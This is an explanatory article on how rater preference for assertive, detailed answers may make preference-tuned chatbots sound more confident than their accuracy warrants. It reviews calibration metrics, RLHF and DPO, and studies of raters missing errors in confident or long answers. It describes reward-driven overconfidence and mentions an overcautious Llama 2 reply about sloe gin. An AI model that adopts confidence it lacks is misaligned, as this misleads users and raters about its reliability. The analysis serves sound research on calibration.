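# Rater preference for assertive answers and the confident tone of trained assistants

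## What is a confident tone, and how do ratings train a model?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learn part of their manner from ratings. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers then train the model to give more answers like those. The ratings are meant to measure quality, but raters also react to tone. If they prefer answers that sound sure, the model could learn to sound sure.

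Asked "What is the capital of Mauritania?", a chatbot might reply "It's Nouakchott", "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott", or "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott". All three replies in this example, from *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), give the same correct answer. "I'm 100% certain" is a strengthener, a phrase that signals certainty. "I'm not sure, maybe" is a hedge, a phrase that signals doubt, which Zhou and colleagues call a "weakener". "It's Nouakchott" is a plain statement with neither.

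Researchers often use word lists to find these phrases. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lists "might", "perhaps" and "probably" among its hedges, and "clearly", "definitely" and "undoubtedly" among its strengtheners. "Not clearly" contains a strengthener but signals doubt, so the study excludes any match with a negation in the three words before it. Some phrases fall between the two groups, and Zhou and colleagues class these separately as "weakened strengtheners".

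A hedge doesn't stand for one exact probability. In 1973, the linguist George Lakoff described hedges as words that make a statement fuzzier or less fuzzy. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) build on his account in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*. They recruited ten people for each of seven languages and asked how confident a model seemed to be that its answer was correct. Each person gave a lower and an upper bound, because a word like "probably" may suggest different likelihoods to different readers.

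A text's assertiveness is how sure it sounds to a reader, whether or not it is accurate. Words that strengthen a claim usually raise assertiveness and hedges usually lower it, but counting these words isn't enough to measure it, because readers tend to take even a plain statement as confident. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had human coders score whole passages for assertiveness, then trained a model to predict the scores.

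### Four things that "confidence" can mean

Assertiveness is a property of the text as a reader sees it. The word "confidence" can refer to assertiveness or to either of two properties of the model. Discussions of overconfidence often shift from these three meanings to accuracy, which is a separate property.

Internal confidence is the probability that the model computes for its answer. On a multiple-choice question, the model assigns a score to each of the letters A to D, a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the probability of the chosen letter is the internal confidence. Internal confidence is harder to measure in free text, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sample five responses to the same prompt and group those that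 mean the same thing. If the responses fall into several groups, internal confidence is low. They warn that both measures are fallible signals and do not reveal the model's "true" uncertainty.

Verbalised confidence is the confidence a model states in words or as a number. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for a score from 0 to 10 alongside its answer and divide it by ten. The score is generated text, so training can change it without changing the model's underlying probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a bad score could mean either that the model has no internal signal of its uncertainty or that it has one and expresses it badly.

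Accuracy is how often a model's answers are right. A single answer is either right or wrong, so accuracy can only be measured over a set of questions.

A model's tone, stated confidence, internal probabilities and accuracy can all differ at once. A model could answer geography questions in plain statements, with an average internal probability of 0.55, rate its confidence at nine out of ten when asked for a score, and be right 70% of the time. Its text would sound sure and its stated score would be too high, while its internal probabilities would be too low. An experiment on one of the four therefore gives little information about the others. For example, training that inflates the scores a model gives on request may leave every "I think" in its ordinary answers.

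### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). Ghafouri and colleagues use "epistemic calibration" for a match between assertiveness and internal certainty, whereas Zhang and colleagues use "calibration" only for comparisons with correctness. The second usage is safer, because a model whose tone matches its internal confidence can still be wrong far more often than its tone suggests.

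Suppose a model answers ten questions, states 90% confidence each time, and gets six right. Its average confidence is 0.9 and its accuracy is 0.6, so the gap is 30 percentage points. Real tests contain answers at many levels of confidence, and the expected calibration error averages the gaps. Researchers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, often called bins, and compute

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

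Here $M$ is the number of groups, $B_m$ is the $m$-th group, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in it, and $n$ is the total number of answers. The term $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of a group's answers that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}$ is the group's average confidence. If the same model also answers ten questions at 60% confidence and gets six right, that group has no gap between confidence and accuracy, so the error over all twenty answers is half of 0.3 plus half of zero, or 0.15.

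The vertical bars in the formula remove the sign, so the error does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) also reports a signed gap, the average of stated confidence minus correctness, which is positive for an overconfident model. However, overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others. If the second ten answers had carried 30% confidence, again with six right, the signed gap would be zero, while the expected calibration error would be 0.3.

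A low error also does not prove that the confidence is useful. If the model had stated 60% confidence for each of its first ten answers, six of which were right, the error would have been zero, but the figure would not have helped a user tell the right answers from the wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that calibration and the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones are separate properties. The measured error also depends on where researchers draw the boundaries between groups.

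The formula is also harder to apply to tone, because it requires a number for every answer and a phrase like "I think it's Nouakchott" does not include one. Someone must first translate the phrase into a probability, as Terranova and colleagues do with the bounds from their annotators, and any error in the translation affects the result.

### From base model to assistant

The training is usually described as a series of steps in a fixed order, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model.

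Training an assistant starts with a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next piece of text by training on a very large collection of writing, mostly from the web. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common on the web.

The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to imitate good answers to example prompts. InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples. The model learns to reply like an assistant and picks up some of the examples' tone before raters compare any answers.

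Then developers collect preference pairs. The model produces two answers to one prompt, and a rater marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The rater may have preferred the chosen answer because it was correct, because it was better organised, or because it sounded knowledgeable, but the stored pair usually doesn't record the reason. Tone can therefore act as a confounder, a property that affects a rating meant to measure something else.

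The pairs serve to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, an estimate of how much raters would like the answer. The link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ is the probability that a rater prefers the first answer to the second. The reward $r(x,y)$ is the number the reward model gives to answer $y$, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ shows that the probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, about 73% when the first answer's reward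 is one point higher, and about 88% when it is two points higher.

Training uses the formula to infer rewards from the raters' choices. It adjusts the reward model to make those choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it reduces $-\log P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)$, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one, by raising the chosen answer's reward relative to the other's. Suppose there are many pairs in which the answers have the same content but one includes a hedge. If raters chose the unhedged version 55% of the time, the best-fitting rewards would put it about 0.2 points ahead. This gap would be the same if the 55% reflected a real difference in quality.

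In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\bigr)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. In the second, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the fine-tuned model from which it started, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ has drifted from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily drift is penalized. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from its starting point to increase reward, which affects how far a small bias can grow. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is reinforcement learning on a reward model fitted to human ratings.

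### Direct preference optimization

The procedure just described needs a second trained network and a stream of freshly generated answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without both. They start from the same goal, reward minus the penalty for drift, and show that the model which best meets it has a definite mathematical form. Turned around, that form expresses the reward through the model itself:

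$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a term that depends only on } x$$

The fraction compares an answer's probability under the trained model with its probability under the starting model. The leftover term is very hard to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between rewards. The training rule therefore needs only preference pairs and the two sets of probabilities. Each step raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, and does so more strongly when the model has the order wrong.

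Direct preference optimization (DPO) and RLHF are both forms of preference tuning, which trains a model towards answers that raters or their stand-ins prefer. DPO has no separate reward model that a researcher could inspect for a bias towards confident answers, though the formula above defines an implicit one. If the chosen answer in a pair is "The capital is Nouakchott" and the rejected one is "I think the capital is Nouakchott", training directly shifts probability from the second wording to the first.

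Actual training in 2026 has more steps than this outline. Lambert describes leading models as going through many rounds of training, with preference tuning as one component. Another component rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. If the checker looks only at the final result, hedging does not affect the reward. In most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods, a strong language model now picks the winner of each pair instead of a person. Any preference for confident answers in such data would have to come from that model, regardless of what human raters like.

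### The hypothesis as a chain

The idea that ratings make assistants sound sure joins four separate claims:

1. Raters favour answers that sound confident over answers that are equally good but sound less so.
2. The preference data record this, so that confident wording is more common, or doubtful wording rarer, among chosen answers than among rejected ones.
3. The reward model learns the pattern and gives a higher reward to the confident version of an answer.
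4. The trained model adopts it, and its answers become more assertive than they would otherwise have been.

Zhou and colleagues argue for the whole chain, using hedges and strengtheners as their measure. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, focus on the last two links. They hypothesise that reward models favour high confidence scores regardless of answer quality, and that this makes models overconfident after RLHF. These scores are numbers that a model gives when asked, so the work bears directly on verbalised confidence and only indirectly on everyday tone.

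Each link needs its own evidence, because each can fail while the others hold. The first link concerns answers that are equally good. If hedged answers are wrong more often, a rater who marks them down may simply be doing the job well, and only an experiment that changes the tone and keeps the content fixed can distinguish that rater from a biased one. Testing the second link means counting phrases in datasets. Even a strong rater bias could barely show up in those counts if, for example, the two answers in a pair seldom differ in tone.

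Researchers can test the third link by giving a reward model the same answer in several wordings and comparing the rewards. Even if the model clearly gave higher rewards to wordings that sound more certain, that would not show that human raters caused the preference, because many training labels now come from other models.

The fourth link is causal and the hardest to establish. Comparing a model before and after preference tuning can reveal a change in tone, but the tuning alters many things at once, and some of the assertiveness may come from the examples used in supervised fine-tuning. Better evidence would come from two training runs that start from the same model and differ only in how they reward tone.

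## Do raters overlook errors in confident or detailed answers?

A rater may score a confident answer highly because they like the tone, or because the tone led them to miss a mistake. A rater who likes the tone can still mark down an answer they know is wrong, but one who misses the mistake will reward the wrong answer.

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports two experiments, the first on which errors lower an answer's overall score and the second on whether an answer's tone changes which errors raters find.

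### What an overall score leaves out

The researchers collected 900 texts from three kinds of task: summarising a news article, describing a product and explaining how to do something. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were human-written examples from the datasets that supplied the prompts.

One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error: factual mistakes, misreported material from the prompt, self-contradiction, irrelevance, repetition, wrong formatting, refusals of reasonable requests, bad grammar, harmful content, and acting like a person, for example by offering to make a phone call. A different group, which did not see this list, scored the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

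Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts the overall score from the ten error marks. Each weight estimates how many points a text loses when that error is present. They used a lasso regression, which sets weak weights to zero, and six of the ten errors had nonzero weights. Refusal had the largest weight. Factual mistakes and misreported material had much smaller ones, so a chatbot lost more points for declining to answer than for getting something wrong. The four errors with zero weights were also the rarest, so there were few examples from which to estimate their effect.

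This doesn't prove that raters are indifferent to the truth. The regression uses the errors that crowdworkers noticed, and they may have missed many. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.94 for refusals, which are obvious, but 0.64 for factual mistakes. Unreliable labels tend to shrink a regression weight even if the thing they measure matters a great deal. The researchers also told the crowdworkers who marked errors to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google but gave no such advice to those who rated quality, so many of the quality raters may not have known that a text was wrong. Either way, the overall scores carried little information about factual accuracy, and training a model on them would do little to make it accurate.

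To check the raters' attention, some pairs included an answer to a completely different prompt. Raters gave that text the lower score more than 97% of the time, so they were clearly reading. But they also marked it as having more factual mistakes and contradictions, although putting a text under the wrong prompt does not change its facts. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick overall impression, which then affects how they judge each separate error. A good impression might therefore lead raters to miss real errors.

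### Changing the tone with hidden instructions

In the second experiment, the researchers added instructions to the prompts and hid them from the raters. They told the models to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" in one set, "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" in another, in complex language in a third, and in simple language in a fourth. A baseline set had no extra instruction. The same four models and Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat produced 1,500 answers in total.

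One group of raters scored each answer's overall quality, another marked its errors, and a third judged how assertive and complex it was. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone as intended.

Telling a model to sound sure could also change how often it is wrong, so the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves and used the error rates they found as estimates of the true rates. The table gives the percentage of answers with each kind of error, excluding refusals.

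| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Gap in points | Misreported material: crowd | Misreported material: researchers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 5.4 | 8.5 | 14.6 | 6.0 |
| None (baseline) | 4.3 | 20.3 | 16.1 | 5.0 | 15.2 | 10.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 22.3 | 2.6 | 19.3 | 16.7 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 | 19.9 | 4.1 | 16.7 | 12.6 |
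| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 | 14.3 | 2.4 | 10.2 | 7.8 |

In the baseline row, crowdworkers reported factual errors in 4.3% of answers, while the researchers found them in 20.3%. This shows only that crowdworkers miss many errors. *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024) similarly found that crowdworkers' ratings of generated answers clustered near the top of the scale, which suggests that the workers were uncritical or could not identify the flaws.

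The evidence of a tone bias is that the gap between crowd and researchers widens from 5.4 points for cautious answers to 16.1 for the baseline and 22.3 for assertive answers. A widening gap is not enough by itself, because the gap would also grow if there were more errors to miss. If raters missed four errors out of five whatever the tone, the gap would be 10 points where 12.5% of answers are wrong and almost 20 points where 24.6% are.

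The error rate the crowd reported fell from 7.1% for cautious answers to 2.2% for assertive ones, while the true error rate rose from 2.5% to 4.9%. The crowd ranked the three tones in the opposite order to the researchers. A constant rate of carelessness cannot explain this, because the crowd's figure would then have risen with the true rate.

The researchers counted fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in the baseline answers, but the crowd counted more. Hosking and colleagues noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowd's higher count is harder to explain. Doubtful wording may have led raters to check more carefully and find real errors, or it may have made them suspicious of correct statements. The table compares only overall rates, not the crowd's and the researchers' judgments of each answer, so it doesn't show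 which happened.

Complex language did not have the same effect. The crowd's estimate of factual errors was nearly the same for simple and complex answers, and the gap between the crowd's and the researchers' estimates was smaller for complex ones. The result for factual errors therefore seems to depend on an answer sounding sure, not just educated. Complexity did seem to hide repetition, which the researchers found in 15.2% of complex answers and the crowd found in 3.2%.

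### How far to trust the result

The "experts" in this study are its authors. They knew the hypothesis, and an assertive answer is easy to recognise even without a label. They acknowledge that their annotations are not strictly unbiased.

They also checked only 300 answers, or 60 for each of the five instructions before removing refusals. The percentages correspond to factual errors in 6 of 48 cautious answers, 12 of 59 baseline answers and 14 of 57 assertive answers. The assertive set had only about two more errors than it would have had at the baseline rate, and even the difference between the cautious and assertive sets could be chance. The study is therefore weak evidence that assertive instructions make models less accurate, but better evidence that assertive answers were not much more accurate, although the crowd saw far fewer errors in them.

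In the first experiment, the researchers combined four ratings of each text by taking the most common verdict, and they describe the second set-up as similar. An error that only one of the four raters notices therefore disappears from the results, so a crowd rate of 4.3% against a true rate of 20.3% does not mean that an individual rater catches only a fifth of the errors.

A more serious problem is that the instructions changed the answers' content as well as their tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, Cohere's Command model gave a recipe under the assertive instruction. Under the cautious one, it gave a disclaimer about its limited knowledge of sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin. Raters are right to score the second reply lower, because it doesn't answer the question. Those who mark more errors in such answers may be reacting to the poor content or to the bad overall impression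 it leaves.

The same problem can be measured in refusals, which rose from 3.5% of baseline answers to 24% of cautious ones. The researchers excluded refusals from the main comparison, which was sensible because a refusal contains few facts to check, but the remaining cautious answers therefore cover a different mix of questions. The researchers reached similar conclusions when they repeated the analysis with refusals included.

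Finally, the models date from 2023. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with 2025 or 2026 models. Newer models make fewer factual mistakes on simple tasks, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, so the gap could have grown or shrunk.

### Quality scores and the Llama 2 comparison

Missed errors affect training only if they change the scores. In the second experiment, overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Cautious answers received the lowest quality scores of the five sets, and assertive answers scored slightly above the baseline.

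As the researchers point out, the correlation does not show what causes what. Raters may give assertive answers better scores, or they may hear good answers as assertive. Raters also judged this quality under the label "persuasiveness", scoring how "assertive and persuasive" the response was. People seldom find a bad answer persuasive, so some of the 0.68 probably reflects an overlap between the two questions. The correlation is also across answers with different content, so it does not show how many points a confident tone would add to a fixed answer.

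Hosking and colleagues also used these ratings to look for an effect of training, plotting each model's average quality against its average assertiveness under each instruction. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B Chat was more assertive than the other models, and the largest Command model (52 billion parameters) was the least assertive. Llama 2 had gone through RLHF, whereas Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores without RLHF. The researchers suggest that RLHF may have increased Llama 2's assertiveness more than its quality.

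They call this evidence preliminary, because the two models differ in much more than that step and the details of their training are not directly comparable. A proper test would start from equivalent base models. There are further reasons for caution:

- Human preferences shaped both models, so the comparison is between two ways of using ratings. It does not compare a model trained on ratings with one that was not.
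- Each model contributes only five averages to the plot, one per instruction.
- A model can look too assertive for its quality because its quality is low. Llama 2 averaged 3.52 for quality and the larger Command model 3.72.
- Llama 2 followed instructions about style more closely, which exaggerates its tone under the assertive instruction. With no such instruction, its reply about sloe gin warned that making it could be tricky or illegal and advised against trying.
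- Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, which makes Command.

The comparison does little more than justify running the experiment properly. Command did earn good scores with a less assertive manner, which shows that quality and assertiveness can vary separately to some degree. Zhou and colleagues looked for the bias in the preference data itself and report that annotators there disfavour expressions of uncertainty.

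### Experiments that change only the wording

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in explanations of moral judgements without changing the content. Each of 800 crowdworkers saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, but in the rest the researchers had removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail.

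The researchers then randomly assigned each explanation a hedged, neutral or confident wording. The hedged version used words such as "might" and "possibly", and the confident one used phrases such as "definitely" and "without doubt". The versions differed by an average of only 1.5 tokens (words or parts of words), so length could not explain the results.

When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, 50.4% of participants said yes for hedged wording, 47.0% for neutral and 40.5% for confident. Confident wording reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording, a statistically significant effect. The 3.4-point difference between hedged and neutral wording was well within the margin of error. This suggests that confident wording reduces people's vigilance more than hedging increases it.

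The percentages in the tone results seem to include participants who reported an error where there was none. They average about 46%, close to the 48% of participants who reported an error across all four kinds of reasoning, including sound reasoning. For the three flawed kinds alone, the figure was about 58%. Confident wording may therefore have made participants less willing to report any error, real or imagined, without making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad. However, the effect was largest for explanations with a missing step, the flaw participants found hardest to notice, so at least some of the unreported errors were probably real.

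Tone had no clear effect on how much participants agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. Trust averaged 2.70 out of 7 for both neutral and confident wording and 2.56 for hedged wording. The results from Park and colleagues therefore support the claim that confident wording reduces the errors people report, but not the claim that it makes them like an answer more. A preference rating is probably closer to the questions about agreement and trust than to a direct request to look for errors. Moral judgements are also an unusual test, because participants could rely on their own opinion of the verdict, and agreement with the verdict correlated with trust in the system at 0.82.

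On questions of fact, tone changed how much people believed an answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 179 people in the United States a model's answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions and asked for the probability that each answer was right. The researchers had the model present the same answer in nine ways, combining three levels of confidence with three lengths. At the shortest length, the whole text was a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" or "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". People gave clearly higher probabilities to answers worded as "sure" than to those worded as "somewhat sure", and higher ones to "somewhat sure" than to "not sure".

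Trusting confident wording is reasonable if it usually goes with right answers, but in a model's text it may not. Ghafouri and colleagues found that how assertive people judged a text to be was only weakly related to the model's internal certainty. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment used a cue that would have helped them with a well-calibrated speaker, but a rater who does the same with an overconfident model will be too generous to its errors.

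The effect of tone probably depends on the reader's language and knowledge. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found a high risk of over-reliance in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, although models hedged more in Japanese than in English. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared models with paid human advisers who tried to influence people's quiz answers, and found that the humans used hedging terms about 40% more often. The study suggests the models' emphatic style may backfire when quiz-takers know the answer is wrong. If so, the bias should be strongest where raters know least about the subject, which is where developers most need them to catch errors.

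### Do longer answers seem more accurate?

A lot of detail can also make an answer sound knowledgeable. The nine-way experiment by Steyvers and colleagues measured this effect. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Texts with no explanation had about nine words.

People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none, even though the answers were the same. The researchers also tested whether longer explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They computed how often a person rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. The result was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical analysis favoured no difference between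 the two.

Most participants lacked specialist knowledge of the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, they could see the model's answer before giving their own, and in the GPT-3.5 experiments they were right 51% of the time, close to the model's 52%. Specialists might get more from a long explanation. The study also measured what participants believed, not which answers they preferred, so it shows that people can mistake detail for accuracy but not that raters would choose the longer answer.

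Other kinds of supporting material can have a similar effect. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who judged claims without help had low confidence in their verdicts. With help, average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when the verdict was wrong. People were more confident with retrieved passages than with a model's explanation.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, measured how length and accuracy affect which answers people prefer. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in about 100 words or about 50, sometimes with deliberate mistakes, and edited the results by hand. The major errors were obvious. One answer, for example, recommended ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. They then asked 377 crowdworkers to choose between pairs of answers, and gave a sample of 200 pairs to 20 people they call experts, who had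 a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country.

They turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one answer will beat the other, counting a tie as half a win.

| Answer | Crowd rating | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| Short, correct | 970 | 1029 |
| Long, several major errors | 1025 | 892 |
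| Short, several major errors | 937 | 832 |

In the crowd's ratings, cutting a correct answer to half its length lowered its score by 121 points, while adding several major errors to a long one lowered its score by 66. At those scores, a long answer with several major errors would beat a short correct one about 58% of the time. The experts preferred the short correct answer, which would win about 69% of the time in their ratings. However, the expert ratings are based on only about 33 comparisons for each kind of answer, and the experts and the crowd agreed little more than chance would predict.

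Choosing the longer answer can be reasonable, because it may be more helpful. Wu and Aji therefore ran a version in which people judged accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy, the crowd rated long correct answers at 1056 and short correct answers at 963, only eight points above short answers with several major errors. The experts also rated long correct answers higher than short ones, 1180 against 1040. These gaps between long and short correct answers are the most direct evidence that people mistake detail for accuracy, since the question was about accuracy and the answers were meant to differ only in length.

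Length bias is hard to measure because longer answers often contain more of what the question asked for. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six language models judged answers, and all six gave higher scores to longer answers to the same question, with typical correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. But the answers came from two families of models, and although one family wrote more than twice as much as the other, their average scores were almost equal, at 0.868 and 0.875. Longer answers to a question scored higher because they covered more points on the marking scheme. This shows that a correlation between length and score is poor evidence of length bias, but it doesn't rule out such a bias in people, because human raters, unlike these judges, usually don't have a fixed list of points to look for.

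Errors in real chatbot answers appear alongside several attractive features. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, to the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. They found incorrect information in 52% of its answers and unnecessary material in 77%. They then asked 12 people with programming experience to compare ChatGPT's answers with human answers from the forum, without telling them which was which.

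The participants failed to recognise 39% of the incorrect answers, although they could run the code and search the web. When the researchers asked why, seven of the 12 mentioned ChatGPT's logical, comprehensive and easy-to-read explanations. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missed errors. With 12 people and 56 pairs of ratings, the study could have detected only a strong link.

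The same participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time and rated it as more correct, by 4.41 to 3.21 on a five-point scale. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in the other 35% of cases, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. The researchers had chosen eight questions for the comparison, and ChatGPT answered five of them incorrectly, so picking among its answers at random would yield a wrong one 62.5% of the time. The study therefore shows that programmers often miss errors in polished answers, but it gives little reason to think that they prefer the wrong ones.

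Kabir and colleagues also compared the language of 2,000 ChatGPT answers with human answers to the same questions. ChatGPT used about 10% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", but no more words of certainty, such as "always". Its answers sounded surer mainly because they expressed less doubt. They were also more formal and more positive, and in the main sample they were longer, so the study does not show which of these features led the programmers to miss the errors.

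## Why do people believe a confident speaker?

When people can't check a claim, they often judge it by how sure the speaker sounds. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic. A rater comparing two answers on an unfamiliar subject is in the same position, so research on the heuristic may help explain why even a careful rater might favour the confident answer, and what would make them stop. The older experiments use human advisers, and some recent ones use AI.

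### How confidence can carry information

Thomas and McFadyen proposed the heuristic in 1995 as a mathematical model of two people who need to agree on a choice. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) explains it with two friends choosing a restaurant. Ava has heard from her sister that one place is much better, and Ben knows nothing about either. If Ava speaks more confidently, Ben can defer to her without hearing her reasons, and both get the better meal.

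In the model, speakers express confidence in proportion to the strength of their evidence, and listeners find more confident claims more persuasive. Thomas and McFadyen showed that a speaker and listener who behave this way reliably reach the choice that is best for both, but only if they want the same thing. A used-car dealer knows more about a car than the customer does, but the customer has good reason to ignore the dealer's confident promise that it will last another five years.

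Pulford and colleagues tested the model in three experiments. In the second, 41 pairs of people judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. Both people saw the same two shapes but, without knowing it, slightly different targets. One person's target nearly matched one of the shapes, which made the answer easy. The other person's target was midway in size between the two shapes, so that person could only guess. The two could talk before choosing. Each earned 40p if both chose the right shape, 20p if both chose the wrong one, and nothing if they disagreed. Both chose the shape supported by the stronger evidence on 86% of trials and the other shape on 8%.

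The difference was smaller, 61% against 32%, in the first experiment, where pairs matched police-style likenesses to photographs of faces. That task was harder, and people could argue about specific features such as ears and hairstyles. Pulford and colleagues conclude that people rely more on confidence when they can't easily put their reasons into words.

In the third experiment, some pairs used instant messaging instead of talking face to face, and the better-informed person was just as persuasive. Persuasion therefore doesn't seem to require tone of voice or facial expression. People in the chats seldom discussed how sure they were. Across both ways of communicating, the person with better evidence suggested an answer first on 73% of trials. People who suggested answers first more often were also more persuasive, even when their evidence was weak. A chatbot normally offers an answer as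 soon as someone asks, whatever its evidence, so readers who take a ready answer as a sign of knowledge could easily trust it too much.

These experiments varied how much people knew but didn't control their tone. The better-informed person may also have given better reasons, so the results don't isolate the effect of sounding sure.

### The overconfident adviser

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had college students evaluate two fictional financial advisers, who each gave the probability that various stocks would rise. The moderate adviser's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, and the extreme adviser's were overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the extreme adviser. A Wake Forest University press release (2001) about Stone's research reports that two thirds of participants would rather hire the overconfident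 adviser.

Suppose both advisers expect the same ten stocks to rise. One gives each stock a 70% chance and the other gives each a 95% chance. If seven rise, both advisers have made seven correct calls, but the second one's confidence was 25 points too high. Price and Stone found that an adviser's confidence affected how knowledgeable students thought the adviser was. In the third experiment, it also affected how many correct calls they thought the adviser had made. Both beliefs were related to which adviser they preferred. The students seem to have taken confidence as evidence of a better record.

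They may also have found the extreme forecasts more useful. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) note in *Cheap talk and credibility* that extreme forecasts distinguish more sharply between outcomes. Someone deciding whether to buy a stock gets more guidance from "95%" than from "55%". Similarly, a rater might prefer a firm answer because it is easier to act on, without believing it any more than a hedged one.

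### When trusting confidence pays

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions. It words 60 answers confidently and gets 48 of them right (80%). It hedges the other 40 and gets 20 right (50%), so its overall accuracy is 68%. If a user accepts the confident answers and looks up the hedged ones, and every lookup gives the correct answer, the user ends up with 12 errors.

The same rule helps a rater who must choose between a confident and a hedged answer with no other information. If confident answers are right 80% of the time, hedged answers are right 50% of the time, and their errors are independent, then only the confident answer is right in 40% of cases (0.8 × 0.5) and only the hedged one in 10% (0.2 × 0.5). When exactly one answer is right, a rater who picks the confident one is correct four times out of five. A rater could therefore favour confidence while trying only to pick the correct answer.

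Now suppose the chatbot starts to word every answer confidently without becoming more accurate. A confident answer is now right only 68% of the time, the average for all its answers. The user who accepts confident answers accepts all 100, including 32 errors. The 20 extra errors come from answers the chatbot used to hedge. Even a user who learns that the chatbot is right 68% of the time can no longer tell which 40 answers most need checking.

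Raters choose confident answers because confidence has gone with accuracy. If training on their choices removes an assistant's hedges, its confident tone no longer indicates that an answer is accurate.

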